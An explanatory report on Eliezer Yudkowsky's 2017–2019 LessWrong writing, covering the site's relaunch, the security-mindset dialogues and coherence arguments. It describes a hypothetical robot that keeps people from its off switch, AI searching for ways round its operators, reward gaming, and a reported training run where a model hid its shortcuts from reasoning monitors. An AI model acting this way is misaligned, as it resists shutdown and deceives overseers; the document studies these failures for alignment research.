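# Eliezer Yudkowsky's posts on the relaunched LessWrong, 2017 to 2019

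## What did Yudkowsky write on the relaunched LessWrong, and for whom?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI works on AI alignment, the problem of making a powerful AI system pursue what its makers intend. In 2009 Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, a discussion site about how to reason well. He became less active there for some years and returned in late 2017, when a new team rebuilt the site. Over the next two years he posted a book, essays and several fictional dialogues there. Some are about AI, and others discuss what makes a sound argument, when an honest person may lie, and whether there is one correct standard of reasoning.

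These subjects appeared together because of how the site began. According to *History of Less Wrong*, a page on LessWrong's wiki, Yudkowsky set up a mailing list around 2001 and grew exasperated with how its members reasoned. He left to do AI safety research, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought such research required. He hoped a community would eventually continue the teaching without him. From November 2006 he wrote with the economist Robin Hanson on a group blog, Overcoming Bias, and his posts there became LessWrong's founding texts, known as the Sequences. So the site's readers were, at least in Yudkowsky's plan, people who might one day work on AI safety.

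### Decline and relaunch

Activity on LessWrong peaked between 2011 and 2013 and was lowest in 2016 and 2017. The wiki history gives several causes. By about 2013, MIRI had enough supporters that Yudkowsky could stop building a community and concentrate on research. Many regulars now met in person in the San Francisco Bay Area, and prominent writers left for their own blogs, where they did not have to consider whether a topic belonged on LessWrong. The wiki's *Rationalist movement* page attributes the decline mainly to the departure of Yudkowsky and other top writers. The old site's managers listed him on LessWrong's *Administration* page as "Departed Spiritual leader", and listed MIRI as the source of money.

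Neglect made things worse. *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, the rebuilders' statement for the closed beta, describes software copied from Reddit around 2009 that almost every developer who tried to improve it failed to fix, and a few moderators who burned out using crude tools. It is hard to say how much each cause mattered, because all of these accounts come from people attached to the site and none separates the effect of losing writers from the effect of poor upkeep.

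Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace did the rebuilding full time. Matthew Graves, who posts as Vaniver, gave part-time support and oversight from MIRI. The team opened the new site to the public in stages:

- A closed beta began in June 2017 at a temporary address, lesserwrong.com.
- The open beta began on 20 September 2017, the date that Vaniver had set in *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20*. Anyone could now create an account.
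- In March 2018 veteran users voted on whether the new site should take over the old address. Vaniver reported the result in the *LW Migration Announcement*: of 376 eligible users, 102 voted to migrate and 15 to turn LessWrong into an archive.
- The switch took place on the evening of 22 March 2018, Pacific time.

Yudkowsky's 2017 posts therefore went to a site still in beta, whose future its users had yet to decide.

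Yudkowsky was the author whom the relaunch team most wanted back, though he did not help build the site. In February 2018 the team introduced tools that let authors with enough karma (points from other users' votes) delete comments under their own posts and ban particular commenters. In the discussion of *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, one user complained that the karma thresholds seemed to have been set to suit Yudkowsky. A team member replied that Yudkowsky would only crosspost if he could delete comments, and that this "was definitely a big consideration", but added that the team had wanted authors to moderate their own posts before it spoke to him. Yudkowsky also asked for a way to delete comments without a visible trace, which the team thought would be useful against spam too.

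Yudkowsky could remove comments on his essays, so the comment threads may not fully show how people received them, though this doesn't mean he removed any.

Much of what followed was crossposted. The security dialogues and "The Rocket Alignment Problem" also appeared on MIRI's blog, and "Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization" came from Yudkowsky's Facebook page. He was writing for overlapping audiences of MIRI's supporters, his own followers and the regulars of the revived site.

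### The posts, October 2017 to 2019

The exact 2018 dates below come from GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong. They are in Universal Time, so the date in California may have been a day earlier.

| Date | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" | Why people should not wait for an agreed signal that advanced AI is near |
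| From 28 October 2017 | *Inadequate Equilibria* (book, in chapters) | When to expect institutions to fail, and when to trust one's own judgment against them |
| November 2017 | "Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia" and "Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve" | Two dialogues on why secure systems are hard to build |
| 7 April 2018 | "Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization" | Judging each step of an argument apart from its conclusion |
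| May 2018 | "Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal" | Objections to a rival plan for alignment |
| 29 May 2018 | "Meta-Honesty: Firming Up Honesty Around Its Edge-Cases" | Being honest about when one would lie |
| 31 May 2018 | "Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking" | Whether good reasoning answers to a single standard |
| 4 October 2018 | "The Rocket Alignment Problem" | A dialogue defending MIRI's mathematical research |
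| 28 October 2018 | "On Doing the Improbable" | Why people abandon worthwhile projects that will probably fail |
| 16 November 2018 | "Is Clickbait Destroying Our General Intelligence?" | Whether online competition for attention wears down habits of thought that people learn from each other |
| 5 December 2018 | "Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism" | Why, if life is good, it does not stop being good at some great age |
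| May 2019 | "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities" | An introduction to theorems about the cost of inconsistent choices, written earlier for another site |

"There's No Fire Alarm" starts with psychology experiments in which people in a room filling with smoke often do nothing if the others present stay calm. A fire alarm tells people about the fire and also makes it socially safe to leave. Yudkowsky argues that nothing will do this for artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability), since experts can be badly wrong about how far off a technology is even when they are about to build it.

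*Inadequate Equilibria* is the longest of these works. MIRI (2017) announced it as a book about "societal dysfunction, exploitability, and self-evaluation". It begins with the idea of an efficient market, in which an ordinary investor cannot expect to find an obviously underpriced share because someone with more money and information would already have bought it. Yudkowsky asks where else this reasoning holds, and whether, for example, somebody would already be using a cheap way to save lives if one existed. He thinks the answer is often no, and he names three kinds of cause. The people who make a decision may gain nothing from getting it right, those who know better may be unable to prove it to those who would act, or the whole system may be stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, in which no party gains by changing its own behaviour alone.

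In one example, Yudkowsky describes his wife's winter depression, which the standard light box had not relieved. He could find no study in which researchers had tried far more light, so he filled their home with bulbs, which he reports seemed to help. One household is very weak evidence about a treatment, but he uses the story to argue that a gap in the medical literature need not mean that experts have looked and found nothing. The later chapters attack what he calls modest epistemology, the view that a person should nearly always defer to the average opinion of experts or peers. He does not want readers to assume the opposite either, and tells them to test their judgment on many small bets.

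The link between the book and the fire-alarm essay is this report's inference, but a fairly safe one. A reader who accepts both will not take the calm of governments and AI laboratories as evidence that alignment is under control.

"Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal" is the most technical of the pieces outside the five main works. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had proposed starting with a modest AI system that imitates a person thinking for a short time. Many copies would work together on harder questions, the developers would train a new system to match the whole group, and the cycle would repeat. Yudkowsky doubted that small imperfections in the imitation would stay small once thousands of copies relied on each other. He also doubted that many brief episodes of thought, with little learning in any of them, could add up to the understanding a brilliant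 researcher builds over years. Even if they could, he saw no guarantee that the combined system would share the good intentions of its parts.

### MIRI's view of alignment

MIRI introduced the first security dialogue as "building off of" a talk Yudkowsky gave at Stanford University in 2016, "AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start". The talk is the best short statement of what MIRI believed when he wrote these posts. Its main example is a robot that has to fill a cauldron. Suppose the programmers give it a score U, which is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not, and the robot picks the action with the highest expected score. This is the action that makes the cauldron most likely to be full. The probability never quite reaches 1, so the robot never has a reason to stop. It can always pour in more water, or guard the cauldron, to raise the probability from 99.99% to 99.999%.

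An off switch does not solve this, because a robot that is switched off is less likely to end up with a full cauldron, so it can expect a higher score on U if it keeps people away from the switch. The programmers might then also award a full point for being switched off, but the robot may prefer to get itself switched off if that is easier than carrying water. MIRI's researchers had looked for a score that would leave a system indifferent to the switch and that the system would pass on to any successor it built, but they had not found a satisfactory one. Yudkowsky's broader claim was that a strong search for high scores puts a design under unusual stress, because it turns up possibilities that the designers never considered. He compared the work to building rockets, where the forces are extreme, to launching space probes, which nobody can repair afterwards, and to cryptography, where an intelligent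 opponent looks for flaws. For these reasons, MIRI preferred agent foundations, its mathematical research on idealised reasoners and decision-makers, to adjusting the AI systems of the day.

In the cauldron example, an obvious way of writing down a goal goes wrong for a perfect maximiser. The example leaves open whether the systems people actually build will be anything like perfect maximisers, and much of the later disagreement with MIRI is about that question.

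The Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations about the technical research", according to the grant write-up quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*. In late 2017 it awarded MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, by far the largest contribution MIRI had received. The security dialogues came out in the same weeks, and the questioner in them is a philanthropist. Yudkowsky does not say that he had a particular funder in mind, but it seems likely that he hoped to reach donors who were sympathetic yet unpersuaded, among other readers.

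### How the site's users judged the posts

In LessWrong's first annual review, users voted on the posts of 2018. Ben Pace published the results in *2018 Review* in early 2020. "The Rocket Alignment Problem" came second with 183 points, behind "Embedded Agents" by MIRI's Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant with 209. "Local Validity" came third with 133. "Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking" was eleventh among posts not about AI (tenth in some copies of the results, which omit a title from that list). "Meta-Honesty" is not on any of the top lists, so it placed outside the first fifteen overall. The security dialogues and *Inadequate Equilibria* were not eligible because they date from 2017.

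Only 59 of 430 eligible users voted, about one in seven, and the median post among the 75 received 17 votes. According to the *2018 Review*, two or three people voting with moderate strength could change a post's score by 10 to 15 points, which could move it about ten places. The team also mistakenly listed the posts in a fixed order for half of the voting period, which drew extra votes to those near the top, and a faulty formula gave users some negative votes for free.

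None of this casts much doubt on second and third place, because the fourth-place post scored 98, well behind "Local Validity". Eleventh place is less certain, since the noise could easily have put "Toolbox-thinking" near the top of its list or off the end.

A more serious doubt is that the vote may have reflected authors' prestige. In the comments on the results, under the heading *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, one participant worried that it had felt more like a ranking by prestige than by truth or usefulness, citing a post by an unpopular author that had sunk to −140, a score hard to explain by its content. If an author's reputation can lower a post's score, the reputation of the site's founder can presumably raise one, since voters knew who had written each post. The result is decent evidence that committed users still valued two of these essays more than a year later,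 but it is not evidence that the arguments are correct or of what AI researchers who did not use the site thought of them.

In written reviews, users explained more fully what they valued. One reviewer on LessWrong, a self-described fan of MIRI who was sceptical of its approach, called the rocket dialogue a solid introduction to the intuitions behind MIRI's research but had reservations about its reliance on analogy. Another thought the idea of local validity was obviously correct, but wished Yudkowsky had kept it separate from his more speculative claims about law and society. Although "Meta-Honesty" was absent from the top lists, it drew 152 comments, nearly four times as many as the rocket dialogue. A reader on GreaterWrong called it probably the most valuable post of 2018 for them personally, more for how Yudkowsky works through problems that might defeat its proposed rule than for the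 rule itself.

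## Why did he say that safe AI needs the habits of computer security?

Yudkowsky thought that a powerful AI system would strain its own design much as a skilled attacker strains a computer network. He had already made this comparison in his 2016 talk, and he developed it in two dialogues dated 25 and 26 November 2017. In the first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a philanthropist called Amber asks Coral, a computer security professional, why security should be a separate subject. Programmers already have to stop their software from crashing, and Amber can't see why keeping intruders out is any different.

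Coral answers with the example of a program that takes in one kilobyte of data at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 binary digits, so there are 2^8,000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2,400. Even if 10^100 of these make the program misbehave, only one input in 10^2,300 is harmful. Random testing would never find the fault, because a computer trying a billion inputs a second would need about 10^2,291 seconds to hit a harmful one, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

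Somebody who understands the program may quickly find an input that breaks it. In one example from the dialogue, a programmer forgets to check an input's length. An attacker sends a string too long for the space set aside for it, and deliberately chooses the extra characters so that they overwrite the computer's record of which instruction to run next. Hardly any random string would have this effect.

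Amber concludes that security is hard because the enemy may be cleverer than the programmer. Coral calls this almost right, and adds: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Coral is referring to optimisation pressure, a systematic search or selection for particular outcomes. Even a brilliant enemy can do nothing to a program that has no harmful inputs, but if a program has a few, any process that selects for them is dangerous, with or without malicious intent. Most of the case for applying security thinking to AI depends on this claim.

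### Hiding the passwords, or not having them

The term "security mindset" comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who uses it for the habit of asking how things can be made to fail. Schneier once opened a toy ant farm with a friend and found a card for ordering the ants. The friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address a customer wrote on the card.

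Yudkowsky divides this habit into two skills, and has Coral admit that the division is new. The easier skill is ordinary paranoia, imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder skill is looking for doubtful assumptions in one's own argument that the system is safe, then removing them or protecting the system in case they are false.

Password storage is an example of the difference. An ordinary paranoid worries that an attacker might read the file of users' passwords, and puts it in a specially protected part of the disk. Amber suggests also encrypting the file and hiding the key somewhere else. Coral asks why not hide seven keys in seven places. But the seven defences are not independent. An attacker who has already read two hidden files has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and the extra code that hides the fourth key may contain the bug that lets them do it.

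Coral would rather the computer not store the passwords at all. Instead, it would store a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the whole file still can't log in with what it contains, so the designers no longer need to assume that nobody can read it.

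They would still protect it, as a second defence in case the hash has a secret weakness. But Coral wants one main defence that should hold by itself, with a simple argument for why it holds. Someone who knows no cryptography might apply twenty home-made codes in a row, trusting that an enemy could not break them all, but an intern at the US National Security Agency would break all of them in an afternoon. LessWrong's *Security Mindset* page similarly describes the aim as a positive argument for a system's security that uses few assumptions, all very certain.

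Coral also wants designers to fix failures that look harmless. Many companies used to send automatic emails from an address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, assuming that replies went nowhere. Somebody registered the domain and received the replies, including bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. A designer could have foreseen this by thinking hard about where the replies might go. Coral prefers that designers remove an unchecked assumption when they see one, without working out how it might cause harm, because that works even on days when they are not being clever.

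### What this means for an AI system

Yudkowsky then steps out of the dialogue to describe a conversation of his own. He had wanted a growing AI system to measure how fast it was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight with nobody watching. The other person thought such rapid gains unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess, and that the system should suspend itself once it had improved by more than a set amount and wait for a programmer to check what happened. If that mechanism worked, the system would be safe in this respect however fast it improved.

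He applies the same reasoning to what the system may do. He would have it use only methods that an operator has approved in advance, so that it waits if the operator is asleep. If it could use any method except those on a forbidden list, operators would have to be present, attentive and quick enough to say no.

Both proposals rest on a general rule that an AI system should never run a search that would hurt people if it found something. Suppose a system looks for ways round its operators and finds none, because they have blocked every route they could think of. Yudkowsky still considers the design a failure, since its safety depends on the search finding nothing. The cauldron robot from the 2016 talk has this fault because its search can find plans that keep people away from its off switch.

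The rule is hard to follow for two reasons. First, a useful AI system will often find methods that nobody thought of, and an operator may be unable to judge whether an unfamiliar one is safe to approve. Second, developers build a modern system by training a neural network, so any searching it does comes from the training and not from code they wrote line by line. An exercise near the end of the dialogue shows that Yudkowsky was aware of this second difficulty.

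In the exercise, designers write down why they believe a system is safe, using only neutral statements of fact. "The password is too hard to guess" does not qualify, because "too hard" depends on what the designers want. Coral would accept "every password has at least 50 bits of entropy", meaning it is as unpredictable as 50 coin tosses, together with "no attacker can make more than a trillion tries". To support the second statement, Coral suggests a limit of one attempt per second on each connection, an attack lasting less than a month, and fewer than 300,000 connections at once. That comes to about 780 billion guesses against some 1,100 trillion possible passwords, so the attacker's chance is below one in a thousand, and the designers can check each of the figures behind that estimate.

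Yudkowsky wanted a better argument for AI safety than "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone". He sketched one in which training can reach only networks with certain properties, and no network with those properties would work out how to kill the programmers. He conceded that even this was not neutral enough. He also did not identify any such properties, so the sketch shows only the form an argument for safety might take.

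### Mr. Topaz's drones and the logistic curve

In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber returns two days later to discuss a company that has raised $100 million to build drones. The drones will fly around poor countries buying and selling goods, using machine learning to set prices. The company's head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security once a prototype works. When Amber asks whether somebody might trick the drones into giving away money, he says that of course the company won't program them to do that.

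Coral concludes from this reply that Mr. Topaz lacks even ordinary paranoia, because he is imagining how the system will work when Amber has asked how it might fail. Amber proposes an adviser on robustness. Coral thinks an adviser would have to win an argument over every inconvenient precaution and would soon run out of goodwill, so the project needs a founder or trusted cofounder with the skill. Investors may be unable to identify such a person, since people who lack the skill can't easily recognise it in others.

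The company also can't add security at the end, because every part that an attacker can reach has to be robust, and so does every part that interacts with it. Coral expects a secure version of a new kind of product to take at least two years or 50% longer to develop, whichever is less, and calls that a very optimistic minimum. Good tools don't remove the disadvantage, because a careless competitor can use the same tools and skip the checks. The person who most fears losing the race is therefore under the most pressure to cut the security work, even though winning wouldn't be worthwhile without it.

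The dialogue does not mention AI laboratories, but one commenter wrote that everything in it applies to them directly, and Yudkowsky very probably intended this. Coral suggests that the same lesson may hold for any complex system that must stay robust under strong optimisation pressure.

Amber argues that raising the drones' chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would do a lot of good. Coral answers that effort tends to multiply the odds of success rather than add a fixed number of percentage points. If the odds are o, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, the chance of success is o/(1 + o). The graph of this chance against the logarithm of the odds is a logistic curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

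Coral puts the odds against Mr. Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. Tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, which still rounds to a 0.0% chance. A project that starts at 15% has more to gain, since work might raise its chance to 30% or 80%. The table shows the effect of a tenfold improvement in the odds from different starting points. Its figures are the writer's illustration, not Yudkowsky's.

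| Chance before | Chance after odds improve tenfold | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 100,000 | 0.0009 |
| 1% | 9.2% | 8.2 |
| 15% | 63.8% | 48.8 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 40.9 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the starting odds, and Coral bases those on a second-hand account of a man Coral has never met. If the starting chance were 1%, which is still pessimistic, the same improvement would be well worth having. So the curve explains why a pessimist may refuse to help a project that an optimist thinks worth improving, but it doesn't show which of them has the better estimate.

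### Objections from readers

In the top-rated comment on Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a former security consultant who posts as daozaich attacked the post's main example. Hashing protects a stolen password file, but on an ordinary website the user still sends the password itself to the server at each login. A fake login page, a malicious script or a leak from the server's memory can expose it. Daozaich described ways for a browser to prove that the user knows the password without sending it. This criticism is more a use of security mindset than an objection to it, since daozaich found an assumption that Coral had left in place, although Coral does mention that something might read the password from memory. It is still a problem for the dialogue, because a deeper solution was already known but hardly anybody used it, and a shortage of people able to think of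 one can't explain that.

John_Maxwell, who had recently taken a course in computer security, questioned Coral's claim that many people may never acquire the deeper skill. Coral's main evidence is the poor state of security on the internet, which John_Maxwell thought incentives explained better, since programmers don't get promoted for attacks that never happen. One of his former employers suffered a serious data breach, paid consultants to inspect its code, and then changed very little about how it worked. He also reported that marks in his class formed a single cluster, whereas an all-or-nothing talent should produce two. His argument about incentives is much stronger than the one about marks, because one set of exam marks is weak evidence and the exam may not have tested the deeper skill.

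Coral praises the operating system OpenBSD for treating every crash as a critical security hole. A reader passed on a friend's correction that OpenBSD often makes programs crash on purpose when they break a rule. This factual error doesn't weaken the wider argument, because a program that stops as soon as it leaves its permitted limits is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from AI.

John_Maxwell posted a much longer criticism under the second dialogue. He said PayPal had succeeded largely by getting good at fighting fraud, a problem its founders had not foreseen. Qubes, a security-focused operating system, keeps programs in separate compartments so that, roughly speaking, only the part that enforces the separation has to be free of faults. This seemed to contradict Coral's claim that everything connected to an exposed part must be robust. He also asked whether Coral could make a million predictions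 as confident as the one about Mr. Topaz and be wrong only once. He noted that a charity working on AI safety has a financial interest in making the problem look hard.

A reader who had discussed the dialogue with Yudkowsky before it appeared wrote the main reply. He agreed that Yudkowsky had given little evidence that the skill is often unteachable, and said the aim had been to alert readers to the possibility. Dividing a system into trusted and untrusted parts, as Qubes does, sounded to him like MIRI's ordinary practice. Another reply pointed out that Qubes had made security its main goal from the start and had security experts in charge. John_Maxwell accepted this, so his best counterexample supported Coral's view of when to start and who should lead, though it was still evidence against the demand that everything be robust. The same respondent then offered Apple's iOS as a real exception,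 since it had become far more secure than he had expected from Apple.

In a later post, *Security Mindset: Lessons from 20+ years of Software Security Failures Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a professional with more than twenty years in attack and defence sides with Yudkowsky, arguing that a system has only the security features that someone designed into it. PayPal is still a fair counterexample, but it could lose money to fraudsters, learn from the losses and carry on. Coral accepts that fixing faults as they appear is sensible where a failure destroys nothing important. Whether that approach suits AI depends on how much damage the first serious failures do.

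None of the replies justifies the figure of a million to one. Someone who habitually doubts their own assumptions should be wary of being that sure about a stranger.

### Does training an AI involve an adversary?

The best-developed objection came more than five years later, in March 2023, when the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) responded to a long interview in which Yudkowsky had again appealed to security mindset. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argued that intuitions from computer security apply poorly to machine learning. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a neural network, or add together the changes from separate rounds of training, and the network often still works, whereas similar tampering with an encryption scheme usually produces nonsense or a security hole.

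Pope's second argument is that AI training, unlike network security, has no attacker who adapts to the defences. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks on a network soon stops almost none, because attackers learn to use the remaining 1%. If a technique gives an AI system good values 99 times in 100, nothing in the training process will learn to defeat it, so Pope regards it as very close to a solution. Some users do try to trick a finished chatbot into misbehaving, but the chatbot is not plotting with them. He concedes that a misaligned AI could become a real adversary, but says it can't corrupt the earlier research meant to prevent it from existing.

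Yudkowsky had accepted part of this before he wrote the dialogues. In *AI safety mindset*, a page last edited in August 2017, he wrote that the AI should not be an adversary "if everything goes right", and called that a large "if". His examples there contain no enemy, and in one of them the AI would be following its instructions exactly. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing what it observes would do science and make art, since both reveal patterns. Yudkowsky answered that it could score far higher by setting up machines that produce encrypted strings of zeros and then reveal the key, which turns apparent noise into something trivially simple.

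In the comments on Pope's post, a critic argued that developers need security mindset when they choose what to reward. Training searches through possible programs for one that scores well, and the critic thought most ways of scoring would produce an AI with the wrong aims. Pope agreed that security mindset would be appropriate towards an AI that was already misaligned, and that preventing systems from gaming their instructions was the right problem to study. He thought researchers had made enormous progress on it. He and the critic disagreed about how often an ordinary search for high scores produces an AI with the wrong aims, though neither believed the training process was trying to trick anyone.

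A mishap at Google bears on that question, although the connection is the writer's inference. "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who read only the reasoning could have thought the penalty was working well.

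Nobody had attacked the system. A model penalised for writing about a shortcut can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and the training did not distinguish well enough between the two. This supports Coral's claim that optimisation can defeat a safeguard without an adversary. It also shows a limit to Pope's 99% argument, which works for a technique that training doesn't affect but less well for one that training pushes against.

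The case gives less support to Yudkowsky's wider pessimism. Google noticed the problem and cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. According to the same report, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Developers were able to make a mistake and learn from it, as PayPal did. One such episode can't show whether they could do the same with a much more capable system.

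Yudkowsky returned to the comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book argues that by default people would lose control of any superhuman AI they built. The book discusses computer security alongside space probes, as the 2016 talk did, and adds nuclear reactors, which can run out of control faster than their operators react. The lesson from security is again that rare cases matter when something is searching for them.

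Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book illustrates vague theory with long parables and analogies instead of giving evidence. They have a stake, since they are answering critics who say that their own work on AI will destroy the world. Their complaint fits the drone story well, because a story about an invented company can't show how often real companies fail that way. It is weaker against the claim about optimisation, which developers can test by training a model against a safeguard and checking whether the safeguard still works.

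## Why did he think idealised mathematics would help to align AI?

In the security dialogues, Yudkowsky could only sketch what a good argument for an AI system's safety might look like. MIRI hoped to get closer to such an argument by studying perfect reasoners, which nobody can build. "The Rocket Alignment Problem" defends that choice. "Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking", posted four months earlier, does not mention MIRI but explains how facts about an ideal can help people who will never reach it. Reading the two posts as parts of one case is this report's inference.

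### The shortest path through a maze

The earlier post starts from a Twitter exchange. David Chapman, a writer with a doctorate in AI, defined rationalism as any claim that there is an ultimate criterion for correct thinking and acting, and likened it to believing in "one weird trick". Julia Galef, a writer and podcast host, replied that there is one correct model in theory, and that no single rule can approximate it in practice, but people can collect tricks that seem to bring them closer. Chapman wondered whether their real disagreement was about the value of a standard that nobody can meet even in principle.

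Yudkowsky calls Chapman's attitude toolbox-thinking and the alternative law-thinking, and explains the difference with a maze. Some route to the exit is the shortest, whether or not anyone can identify it. A walker with a poor memory does well to keep the left hand on the wall, which works if connected walls run from the entrance to the exit. If the maze's owner truthfully says that a right turn stays on the shortest route, the walker should still go left, because leaving the wall even once may mean circling a detached block of walls forever. The left-hand rule is the best policy for this walker, even though it does not give the shortest route. Knowing that the two differ might lead somebody to write a phone app that maps the maze.

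Thermodynamics has a similar limit. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of that heat into work. Only an ideal machine, the Carnot engine, reaches the limit. Engineers can't build one, but comparing a real engine with it helps them see where the real one wastes heat. The limit applies even if engineers never think about it, just as the geometry of the maze holds, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "even if you own a bicycle".

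He thinks uncertain reasoning has laws of this kind. One is that no method of revising a probability given evidence has a higher expected score than Bayes' rule, the standard formula for doing so. To illustrate with numbers that are not his, suppose a forecaster considers rain and dry weather equally likely, then sees a type of cloud that is four times as common before rain. Bayes' rule turns even odds of rain into 4 to 1, or 80%. Suppose also that the forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happens, so that a perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score less. The expected score for stating a probability q of rain is then 0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q).

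| Stated chance of rain | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 70% | −0.526 |
| 80% | −0.500 |
| 90% | −0.545 |

The slope of this curve is 0.8/q − 0.2/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.8. Any other answer does worse, whatever method produced it. But the best answer depends on how forecasts are scored. If forecasters earned the probability itself as points, the best answer would be 100%. Yudkowsky makes the same reservation about the maze, where the shortest route is best only for someone who cares about nothing but distance.

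### What the toolbox side could answer

Yudkowsky gives some good examples in support of his opponents' view. A person devoted to the shortest path may send a wheelchair user up a flight of stairs. A trader may assume that mortgage investments fail independently because this makes the mathematics neater, prove that a bundle of them is almost perfectly safe, and ruin the firm. He replies that some people do make such mistakes and need a lecture about having many tools, but others need one about ideals.

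Several readers thought he had misdescribed the other side. One objected that law-thinking goes wrong when people mistake their model of the world for the world, and that the post is mostly about something else. Another said Chapman's view was that a maze is not a geometrical object until somebody describes it as one. A third quoted Chapman as saying that by "rationalists" he did not mainly mean the LessWrong community, much of whose best work he admired. Chapman's typical example was the logical positivists, an early twentieth-century school of philosophy.

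The objection about models is serious. Suppose the cloud is only twice as common before rain, so that the chance of rain is two in three. A forecaster who applies Bayes' rule perfectly to the wrong figure still says 80% and can expect a score of −0.685. A colleague who says 70% out of habit can expect −0.639. Both results are consistent with the law, since the best possible expected score is −0.637, for saying 67%. But the careful forecaster does worse because of a mistaken description of the weather, which no theorem about updating would have corrected.

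Yudkowsky is right that a problem has an ideal answer once somebody has specified it. But alignment is so poorly understood that specifying the problem may be most of the work, and the toolbox side has a strong case about that part.

### What coherence theorems are meant to show

The laws that matter most for AI are coherence theorems, which show that anyone whose behaviour breaks certain consistency rules is following a strategy that another strategy beats. Yudkowsky introduced them in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which he posted on LessWrong in 2019. The essay describes someone who prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. Starting with a slice of mushroom pizza, this person pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps for onion and back to mushroom for free. They end up with what they started with, minus a penny. No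 set of numerical scores for the three toppings could match these preferences.

The essay extends the idea to a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he spends $1,000,000 on a transplant that saves one life instead of on ten $100,000 dialysis machines that would each save three, he saves 29 fewer people than he could have. Unless he wastes lives in this way, his choices will look as if he had put a consistent price on a life, even if he never thinks of a number and would find pricing a life offensive.

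The argument uses bets to cover probabilities. Someone who assigns a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails will give up one apple for a bet that returns 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, because they value the bet at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They lose 0.2 apples whichever way the coin lands.

Another example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin toss first decides whether the person gets to play. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that selects between the two options. Before the toss, such a person pays a penny to set it to the $5 million gamble. If they win the toss, they pay another penny to switch it back to the certain $1 million.

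Yudkowsky acknowledges that none of this is a proof. He thinks the real argument for expected utility is statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, but says he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration.

From these examples, he predicts that even a very capable AI wouldn't be perfectly consistent, since checking every possibility would take too much computation, but that people would be unable to spot its remaining mistakes. To them it would look like the cauldron robot, which tries to maximise a utility function (a score for each outcome). If capable systems tend to resemble that robot, they may also share its reason to keep people away from the off switch.

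### Does consistency imply a goal?

The best-known objection came from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley. His *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to every history of the universe in which it makes exactly those twitches, and 0 to every other history. The robot always scores 1, so it is a perfect maximiser, but it makes no plans and does not try to stop anyone switching it off. The pizza buyer may likewise be maximising utility, since they may simply enjoy swapping slices in that order.

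In a later comment, Shah considered the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the most familiar result of this type. In a world without uncertainty, it requires little more than that an agent who chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. He found it absurd that such a modest rule could show that AI will take over the world. One of Yudkowsky's defenders objected that Yudkowsky's essay does not use that theorem. The correction is fair, but the inference from consistency to dangerous goals still fails, because the twitching robot meets the consistency condition however one derives it.

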